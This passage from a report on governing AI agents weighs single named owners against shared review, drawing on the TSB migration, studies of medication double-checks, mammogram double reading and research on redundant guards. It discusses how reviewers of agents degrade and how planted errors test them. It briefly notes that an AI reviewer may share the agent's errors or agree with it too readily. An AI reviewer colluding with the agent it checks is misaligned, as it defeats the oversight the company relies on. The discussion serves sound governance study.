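The PRA also cited a survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, which asked bank employees whether their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is better evidence because the employees were judging somebody else. But the survey covered a widening group of employees and had no comparison group of banks outside the regime.

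Formal action was rare. There were some 7,850 senior management functions, but in about four and a half years firms told the PRA of 16 cases in which they had disciplined a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules. The PRA thought this number modest. It had opened investigations into 26 individuals since January 2016, but most of the cases it had brought concerned conduct under older rules.

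A low count could mean that the regime deters misconduct or that firms prefer not to report their own executives, and we can't tell which from the figures. The evaluation is reasonable evidence that banks became clearer about who was responsible for what, but weak evidence that they became safer.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the Treasury and both regulators began consulting on a lighter version of the regime. They aimed to halve its burden on firms while keeping individuals accountable (HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026)). The regulators published a first set of changes in April 2026, most of which took effect on 24 April (Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026)). These covered temporary cover, criminal record checks and the paperwork on responsibilities, among other things (the FCA's *Senior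 Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026)).

The larger changes concern staff below the senior managers. The regime's certification rules require a firm to confirm every year that employees who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs. Several respondents told HM Treasury that the certificate had become a formality. The government decided to remove this requirement from legislation, along with the detailed provisions on statements of responsibilities, and to let the regulators write their own rules. It also plans to let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval.

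On 22 October 2026 the regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people. The FCA expects its proposals to save firms £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned that allowing firms to make some senior appointments themselves could let in unsuitable people.

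After ten years, the government and regulators want to keep the named senior manager and cut much of the checking around the role. Their stated reason is economic growth, so the reforms are little evidence of whether the checks prevented harm. Some respondents to the Treasury also warned that having too few senior roles could leave gaps or overburden the people who remained.

The PRA has issued guidance on which senior managers should handle the risks of algorithmic trading and crypto assets. In 2020 it recommended that supervisors use existing responsibilities wherever possible instead of adding new ones. Under that approach, responsibility for AI agents would often fall to the chief operations function, which covers a firm's internal operations and technology. But an agent that handles refunds or loans also does work that another senior manager is responsible for, so the firm would still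 have to decide where one manager's responsibility ends.

### TSB's migration

The regime's clearest test on a technology project came at TSB, a British retail bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell, which made a takeover bid in March 2015, expected to save money by moving TSB onto a version of its own platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, together called SABIS, would build and run it.

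Carlos Abarca was then chief executive of SABIS in Spain and Sabadell's chief process and information officer. He began designing the migration in July 2015, and in October TSB hired him as its chief information officer.

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), which explains why the regulator fined him, quotes his responsibilities. He held the catch-all function under the regime and was responsible for the bank's technology, for designing and managing the migration, and for the relationship with SABIS. TSB's risk register named him as owner of the risk that the migration would make the bank's services unstable and harm customers. The bank had split its duty to supervise suppliers between him and another senior manager, but he was clearly the one responsible for supervising SABIS.

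TSB had other checks besides a named owner. Every executive on its main committee had to confirm that their function was ready. A risk team and the internal auditors each gave the board an opinion, and outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports. The memo recommending that the bank go ahead ran to 972 pages.

The bank first planned to switch systems on 5 November 2017. When it became clear that TSB would not be ready, Abarca played a major part in postponing the move. The new plan soon fell behind too. In January 2018 the risk team warned that an April date would depart from three of the 15 principles the bank had adopted to limit the danger of the move.

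SABIS also showed signs of trouble. Some services, including the mobile app and cash machines, had already moved to the new platform and had not run smoothly. In October 2017 a report that Abarca helped to produce found that testing had missed some defects and that recovery from failures was too slow. SABIS depended on 85 other suppliers, with which TSB had no direct contracts. That month's risk report to the board warned that TSB still could not understand its full exposure. Even so, TSB never formally reassessed whether SABIS was able to do the job.

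### A letter and a paragraph

On 4 April 2018 SABIS asked its four most critical suppliers to confirm that they were ready. The next day, after three had replied, it wrote to Abarca that it was confident in the platform. A few tests remained, but SABIS felt "comfortable" that they would reveal no cause for concern. The letter and the suppliers' confirmations all mentioned unfinished tasks or tests, with one exception.

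The fourth supplier replied on 10 April, the day the board was meeting to decide whether to commit to the migration and give up its fallback, a separate copy of the Lloyds system. Abarca did not ask for updated confirmations before the final decision, and he did not check whether SABIS had questioned what its suppliers told it.

On 17 April Abarca signed a statement for the board. Its one paragraph on SABIS reported SABIS's assurance that it would be ready and ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." He did not explain why. The letter itself was in an online data room but not in the board's papers. The board was therefore relying on Abarca's assurance about SABIS, which relied on SABIS's assurance about its suppliers, and the suppliers had partly been describing what they expected to finish.

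TSB switched over on the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data moved successfully, but online, telephone and mobile banking all failed to some degree, and the problems reached all 550 branches. TSB had essentially no way to go back to the Lloyds system. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December.

The PRA fined TSB £18.9 million in December 2022. In April 2023, almost five years after the migration, it fined Abarca £81,620. His income for the tax year before the failure was about £777,000. The PRA took 15% of that and deducted 30% because he had agreed to settle. The fine came to between five and six weeks' pay. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

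### What naming Abarca changed

Having a named executive made the failure much easier to investigate. Valukas could not establish who had closed GM's 2005 investigation. The PRA, however, had documents written well before the migration that gave Abarca responsibility for SABIS, so he could not claim that supplier oversight belonged to a committee. The PRA could compare them with what he did and identify the missing check.

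But naming Abarca did not ensure that anyone made that check, and it may even have discouraged others from making it. The executives' statements were identical except for his extra paragraph on SABIS, and the board relied on that paragraph. His signature could make one supplier's letter look like the bank's own judgment, much as QinetiQ's approval made the Nimrod safety case look verified.

The migration might have failed even if Abarca had been more sceptical. The direct causes were mostly faults in configuration, capacity and coding, and the PRA concluded only that his failings contributed to the disruption. TSB is also a poor case for comparing a named owner with shared review, because the bank had both and neither stopped the migration. A single failure also can't show how many bank projects went well because a named executive asked hard questions.

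The case is more useful as a guide to what an owner should sign. At the retailer, the equivalent of the SABIS letter would be an email from the agent's supplier saying that the agent cannot pay out on frozen accounts. The owner could ask a colleague to freeze a test account and file a complaint from it. If the agent issued store credit, she would know within ten minutes that the supplier was wrong.

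### Responsibility without authority

The most common objection to a single owner is that she will be held responsible for work she can't control. Abarca had no contracts with SABIS's suppliers, and General Pilkington could not get an experienced F-15 pilot for his staff. The retailer's named owner may not be allowed to see the fraud team's list of frozen accounts, let alone change it.

A supporter can reply that an owner doesn't need authority over other departments if she can refuse to go ahead. Abarca could have withheld his signature until SABIS produced better evidence. An owner who can switch off an agent's permissions has similar leverage over any department that wants the work done.

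That reply is convincing for customer service but not for the fraud team, which loses nothing if the agent stops issuing credit and so has no reason to hurry. The owner would need a right to the fraud team's information, and only someone senior to both departments could grant that right. Refusing also becomes harder once customers depend on the agent, because a company that has dismissed its refund clerks can't easily switch it off for a week.

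The owner may also favour the department she comes from. Abarca had run part of the supplier he was later responsible for supervising. The PRA found that TSB as a whole had relied too heavily on SABIS because the two belonged to the same group, but it did not accuse Abarca of bias. His knowledge of the platform was presumably one reason to hire him. George Baber was responsible for both safety and savings on the Nimrod, and gave too much attention to the savings.

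One response is to choose an owner senior to all the departments, but Pilkington and the Robodebt minister were too far from the work to notice what was missing. Another is to make the owner's bonus depend on losses in every department the agent affects. Evidence from banking gives this only modest support. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious risk events that led them to cut a responsible person's variable pay, but the PRA could not show that naming senior managers had added anything to older rules on pay.

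A company can also keep one owner but require someone else to approve some of her decisions. Reid and colleagues recommend extending to agents the old rule that nobody should both start and approve a consequential action. The owner in customer service could then propose letting the agent issue store credit, but someone in the fraud team would have to agree, though she would still answer for the result.

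Critics also suspect that the owner's real job is to take the blame. The reasonable steps test gives some protection, because a manager who made proper checks has a defence even if the project fails. Punishing Abarca also didn't spare TSB, which paid more than 200 times as much as he did.

The risk of blame can still distort how owners behave. When the trade body UK Finance surveyed its members with the law firm Ashurst, some complained that the regime had encouraged a focus on recording decisions at the expense of wider culture (UK Finance's *SMCR*). Records are valuable, as GM's undocumented safety meetings showed, but they are not enough, since TSB had plenty. An owner who spends her time documenting decisions to protect herself may have less time to test the agent.

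The banking regime also depends on having few owners. Its 7,850 functions average about five per firm, and firms described the layer of certified staff beneath them as a formality. Yet Elsayed and Jones report that some companies already have thousands of agents, many of them built by employees with no technical training. A handful of senior owners could not know what each agent does, and dividing the agents among thousands of junior owners would leave them with people who could not overrule another department. It would make more sense to reserve senior owners for agents that can move money or act in several departments, and to rely mainly on automatic limits for the rest. Four-fifths of the executives in Elsayed and Jones's survey rated safeguards that block an agent from breaking policy as critical or highly critical.

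## Shared review: the proposals, and what studies of second checks have measured

The refund agent's single owner can judge only what she can see, and no department at the retailer sees everything the agent does. The fraud team knows which accounts it has frozen, finance knows what store credits cost, and compliance knows how the company treated the last customer with the same complaint. Shared review is meant to bring that knowledge together. If a fraud investigator had been required to approve the store-credit permission, she would probably have asked what would happen on a frozen account.

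Departments that bear a risk also have a fair claim to a say in the decisions that create it. Customer service benefits from fast refunds, but the fraud team has to explain any that go to fraudsters. If the fraud team took part in the review, it would not have to rely on an owner from customer service to represent it.

Reviewers also tend to miss different errors. If two people examine a case separately, an error goes through only if both miss it. This is the usual reason for second checks in hospitals, banks and software companies, and studies have measured how well some of these checks work.

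### How six German agencies review digital projects

Public bodies already have a form of shared review for new software. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) asked whether this review could handle AI agents. They interviewed six German officials at six agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal).

In these agencies, separate specialists handle data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and they have considerable authority, including the power to veto projects. Project teams consult them when a specific event requires it, such as a new project, type of data or feature. Once the specialists approve a project, the agencies generally do not treat oversight as ongoing. Only one official described an AI-specific body with formal authority.

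This arrangement suits software that stays the same between approvals. At the retailer, giving the agent permission to issue store credit might count as a new feature and prompt a review. But the software had not changed when the agent first used that permission on a frozen account, so no one would have called the specialists. Schmitz and colleagues add that agents produce events so often that consulting a separate unit about each one would cost far too much.

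According to Reid and colleagues, approving agents in advance is also difficult because assessors have to sign off on a system whose possible actions nobody can list. As a result, many agents never get past the experimental stage. Companies usually respond by narrowing what the agent can do until it fits an ordinary risk assessment.

The German officials often described relations between project teams and compliance specialists as adversarial. The specialists seldom take part in development, so they ask for changes late, and the two sides go back and forth over the project's scope. Some officials admitted to "self-censorship", cutting a project down before the specialists saw it. Teams may have dropped risky features because they expected a review, or useful ones to avoid an argument. The interviews do not show which was more common.

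Officials who had worked in steering teams, where compliance specialists helped to manage the project, reported more success and less friction. A specialist in such a team can object while a design is still easy to change. But she may become attached to a project she helped to shape, which is a reason to keep some review outside the team. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that the departments using an agent do most of the daily oversight, with central coordination. They would keep some oversight central because working with an agent may influence its supervisors' judgement.

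Six interviews provide limited evidence. The officials all came from one country and had taken a course on AI that the first author coordinated, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues. They described existing digital projects, from which the researchers inferred their conclusions about agents. The officials' reports of success are also a poor measure of safety, since a project can launch smoothly and still do harm.

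Private companies seem to have similar divisions. For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed fifteen professionals in Ireland and the UK, whom they found through their own networks. Ten mentioned isolated departments or gaps in communication, and three mentioned AI councils or steering committees. The interviews are better evidence that these divisions exist than that the councils help, because they do not measure whether the councils prevented any mistakes.

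### Joint accountability for business, technology and risk leaders

In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026), an independent researcher, proposes a more formal kind of shared review. He would score the gap between who is officially allowed to make a decision and who makes it in practice, partly by comparing the official approver of past decisions with the person who actually decided. A company could then use the score when setting an agent's permissions.

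Three people would first have to approve the score. Someone from the business would confirm that the written policy is current, an engineer would confirm that the records are complete and undistorted, and someone from compliance, audit or risk would confirm that the planned use is proportionate to what is at stake. The database would treat a score as incomplete until all three had signed.

Shariff also wants the leaders of business, technology and risk to be accountable "jointly, not severally" for a company's whole programme of agents. He argues that if the chief information officer owns it alone, business managers will treat the controls as a formality, engineers will measure whatever is easiest, and auditors will inspect decisions they had no part in.

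Giving each reviewer a different question is the better part of this proposal. The three organizations behind the Nimrod safety case could each assume that another had done the real checking. That assumption is harder to make when only the engineer has vouched for the records. Joint accountability is riskier, because three leaders who are all responsible for everything can each shift responsibility to the others, as GM's employees did after their committee meetings.

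The proposal also divides reviewers by profession rather than by who bears the risk. At the retailer, customer service could confirm the policy, an engineer could confirm the records, and a risk manager could confirm that the action was proportionate, without anyone asking the fraud team. Shariff says he has not tested the scoring method and presents it as a research agenda, with a pilot still to come.

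### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals provide better evidence because researchers can watch the checks. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses at a children's hospital giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients, and recorded how they carried out each check. A reviewer who did not know whether a second nurse had checked a dose compared the observations with the patient's records to find errors.

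Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 doses (1%) got an independent check. Another 92.5% got what the researchers call a primed check, in which one nurse shared information that could influence the other, such as what she thought the dose should be. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

The required double checks made no clear difference to errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the uncertainty range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours per thousand doses.

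Under the policy, nurses could decide whether to double-check the other 1,577 doses, and they chose to do so for 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses they double-checked, with a range from 5% to 46%. A nurse who asks for help because something looks odd may get a more attentive check than one who needs a second signature. Or the nurses who asked may already have been more careful. The study can't separate these explanations because the checks weren't assigned at random.

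The study's 36 independent checks are also too few to show how well independent checking works. But the study is good evidence that a hospital can comply almost perfectly with a rule and hardly ever get the kind of check it probably intended. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a later review, also distinguishes completing a check from thinking independently. The obstacles it lists include interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary.

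Other research on double-checking medicines is mixed. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found 13 studies of very uneven quality, only three of them randomized. A hospital audit, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, linked double-checking to lower odds that an error would be harmful. The audit was retrospective, so other differences between the cases could explain the link.

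In a primed check at the retailer, customer service would message the fraud team to confirm a £180 credit described as "within normal limits". In an independent check, the investigator would first review the complaint and the account, write down what she would do, and then compare her answer with the agent's.

### External approval of software changes

Many companies require a change advisory board, or a senior manager outside the team, to approve changes to their software. One purpose is segregation of duties, a common regulatory requirement that someone other than a change's author approve it. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme now at Google Cloud, has studied whether such approval helps.

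The *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) drew on six years of research and data from more than 31,000 professionals. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* summarizes the findings on approvals. Approval from outside the team was associated with slower delivery, and the researchers found no evidence that a more formal external review was associated with fewer failed changes. They found support for the idea that slow approvals can increase risk, because teams save up work and release it in larger batches, which are more likely to fail.

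These findings are correlations in what people reported about their own workplaces. A company with fragile systems may add approvals because its changes keep failing, which would hide any benefit from the approvals. The reports also include only failures that someone noticed. People notice a broken website within minutes, but they may never notice that a refund agent treated two similar customers differently.

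DORA still recommends a second check, but by a colleague close to the work and supported by automatic tests and monitoring, because in its view people far from a change may not understand its effects. Amazon introduced a similar kind of peer review after its December interruption. The boards would still coordinate teams and decide on trade-offs between speed and business risk, which the retailer's departments disagree about.

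Britain's Financial Conduct Authority also doubted that the boards worked as a check. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes its finding that the boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that at some firms the board rejected no changes in 2019. The firms averaged 35,000 changes each that year, and those they called major were more than twice as likely as other types to cause an incident, according to The Full FX's *FCA Highlights Risks of Technological Change*.

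A high approval rate is suspicious, but it does not prove that a board is useless, because teams may prepare more carefully or drop weak proposals when they know a board will review them, as some of the German officials did. The companies would learn more from checking how many faulty changes the board approved.

### Two readers for one mammogram

In breast screening, a second reader finds additional cancers. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms taken between July 2013 and January 2015, each read by two people who didn't know each other's opinion. The first readers recalled 2,928 women for more tests, which found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women, and 82 of them had cancer.

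The second reader therefore raised the number of cancers found by 13% and the number of recalls by 21%. For 530 of the additional women recalled, the recall found no cancer. A cautious reviewer at the retailer would similarly delay refunds to honest customers.

The study compares the results of two readers with those of the first reader in the pair, not with those of someone working alone. If the first readers were less careful because they knew a colleague would also look, the second reader added less than the figures suggest. The additional cancers also tended to have a more favourable grade, so finding them may have mattered somewhat less on average.

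The English programme shows that how disagreements are settled matters. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* examined the screenings of 401,682 women at 22 centres, again with two independent readers. Among women who had been screened before, the first readers wanted to recall 3.90% and the second readers 3.61%. Disagreements went to arbitration, and the final recall rate was 3.01%. A second opinion can therefore reduce false alarms as well as add them, although arbitration may also overrule a reader who was right.

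The readers' independence probably explains part of the contrast with the hospital wards. Both readers form their own opinion from the original image, whereas most of the nurses heard or saw at least part of a colleague's answer. But the tasks also differ in other ways. Reading images is the readers' main job at that moment, while a nurse may have to leave her own patient to check someone else's dose. Screening also has follow-up tests that show whether a reader was right, whereas a company may never learn that it refunded a fraudster.

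### When more guards mean less security

After the September 2001 terrorist attacks, the United States hurried to put more guards at its nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. His three reasons also apply to other kinds of checkers.

An added part can create a new way for a system to fail. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, explains this with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. A second engine protects against the first one stopping, but each engine also adds a chance of a fire that destroys the aircraft. Similarly, each new guard could be working for the attackers. At the retailer, each additional reviewer who can change the agent's permissions has a login that a fraudster could steal.

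Sagan's second reason is shirking. Guards who know that others are on duty may be less alert. The same diffusion of responsibility may have affected the shadow crew on the AWACS. His third reason is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel better protected. For example, customer service might ask for a higher limit on store credits because three departments now check them.

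The designer Don Norman added a fourth reason in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), which is that the most dedicated employees will find a way around a safety measure that gets in the way of their work. He also cited NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had helped review before it crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. Norman suspected that the number of reviewers contributed to the failure. That is plausible, but nobody knows whether a smaller group would have noticed the error.

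Sagan's argument depends on how strongly people affect one another. In Bunn's (2004) model of shirking, from *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the force fails only when every guard fails, two guards together are 84% effective, three are 83%, four are 76% and five are 56%. With six guards, each guard's effectiveness falls to zero.

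Bunn then changed the model so that each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, instead of by 15 points. The force reaches about 92% with four or five guards, then declines only slowly. If the reduction is 5%, the force gets close to 100% and stays there for any realistic number of guards. Bunn thought this kind of model more plausible, since many sites around the world employ large guard forces.

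More people can also make each person more effective. Guards who would run away if hopelessly outnumbered may stay and fight if they have enough colleagues. A larger force can also require two people to be present for any critical task. Similarly, a junior fraud investigator may find it easier to block a popular agent if someone from finance agrees with her.

Bunn pointed out that no public data showed which assumptions were right. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation supported Sagan's argument about failures that affect the whole system, and shirking made those failures worse, but the simulation did not show that overcompensation alone reduced security. A simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions, so it doesn't settle how much real guards shirk. Bunn suggested collecting data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into a site. He wanted outsiders to design the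 exercises, because guards would be unlikely to take seriously the idea that their own shirking was a problem.

### The arithmetic of reviewing refunds

The same reasoning applies to people who review an agent. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer working alone misses 30% of the agent's errors. If a second reviewer is equally good and independent of the first, the two together miss 30% of 30%, or 9%.

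Now suppose that each reviewer relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 45%. Each misses 55%, and together they miss 55% of 55%, or about 30%. The retailer is then paying two people for about the same result it used to get from one. Two reviewers who relax less than this are still better than one.

Shared blind spots reduce the benefit of a second reviewer even if neither reviewer becomes less careful. For example, one error in ten might be invisible to both, perhaps because store credits do not appear on either screen. If each still catches 70% of all errors, together they miss about 14%, instead of the 9% they would miss if their misses were independent. Adding more reviewers with the same screen could not bring the figure below 10%.

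Volume is a separate problem. If the agent handles 3,000 refunds a day and each review takes two minutes, checking all of them would take each participating department 100 hours a day, the work of more than twelve people on eight-hour shifts. A company that could staff these reviews would have little reason to use the agent.

Reviewing 2% of the refunds, or 60 a day, takes each department two hours. A random sample of that size works well for common faults. If one refund in 20 has the same fault, the sample will include about three examples a day. But if the fault affects only one refund in 1,000, an example will turn up about once every 17 days, and a reviewer who catches 70% of faults may still miss it.

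The retailer could do better by choosing some cases on purpose. If 30 refunds a day involve accounts with a fraud hold, one department could check all of them in an hour. This depends on someone knowing that those accounts are likely to have problems, so the random sample is still useful for finding faults that nobody expected.

### Load limits, planted errors and the power to stop

Reid and colleagues propose several controls for the people who review agents. Like Brandwine at Amazon, they expect people who approve requests all day to do it badly, and they warn that reviewers may eventually lose the skills they need to judge an agent's work. Review can deteriorate in these ways for a long time before any harmful action gets through.

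A company would limit how much work each reviewer gets in a given period, with different limits for different levels of risk. It would also track how long requests wait, how long a reviewer spends on each and how often she overrules the agent. When the work exceeded the limit, the company would have to slow the agent down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. At the retailer, 60 random cases and 30 frozen accounts would take one reviewer three hours a day. If the number of frozen accounts suddenly rose to 300, the agent would have to wait.

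To keep the load manageable, Reid and colleagues would let automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people would still review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have a large effect. But someone still has to sort the actions correctly, and the retailer would probably have put small store credits in the low-risk group.

To address shirking and empty approvals, the company plants cases it knows to be wrong in the reviewers' normal work and counts how many they catch. It can also have someone re-examine real past cases without time pressure and compare the results with what reviewers catch on a busy day. Without such a test, the retailer could not know whether its reviewers catch 70% or 45% of the errors.

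In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted hazards, the typical participant identified or avoided six of the eight items in the test but performed only one of the seven steps in the double check. A signed form would not have shown the skipped steps. People in a simulation know they are being tested, so a company should mix planted errors into ordinary work without announcing which cases they are. It must also make sure that no money leaves the company if a reviewer approves one.

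Planted errors are limited to those someone has thought of. The retailer won't plant a case of store credit on a frozen account if nobody there has imagined it. Reid and colleagues also suggest giving reviewers finished work and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. A reviewer who tried this with the £180 credit would have to explain why the card refund failed, which would lead her to the fraud hold.

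Reviewers also need the authority to stop the agent, pause the work, withdraw its access to a tool or reverse actions that are not yet final. With that authority, the fraud team's reviewer could switch off store credit on frozen accounts as soon as she found the problem. The retailer would have to give her that ability in the software, since complaining to customer service would be much slower.

Reid and colleagues would also reserve some decisions for people, so that reviewers keep their skills. Using a second AI model as the reviewer would remove the limit on hours, but they caution that it can make the same errors as the agent or agree with it too easily. Its review would then be more like a check by a nurse who has already heard the answer than a second reading of a mammogram.

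Reid and colleagues describe these controls but report no trials of them, so each is supported only by reasoning about the problem it is meant to solve. None of them settles an honest disagreement between departments. The fraud team and customer service could both study the store-credit permission carefully and reach opposite conclusions. If either can stop the agent, the fraud team can block every credit while complaints pile up. If both must agree to stop it, customer service can keep it running. English breast screening sends such disagreements to arbitration, but the retailer would first have to choose an arbiter.
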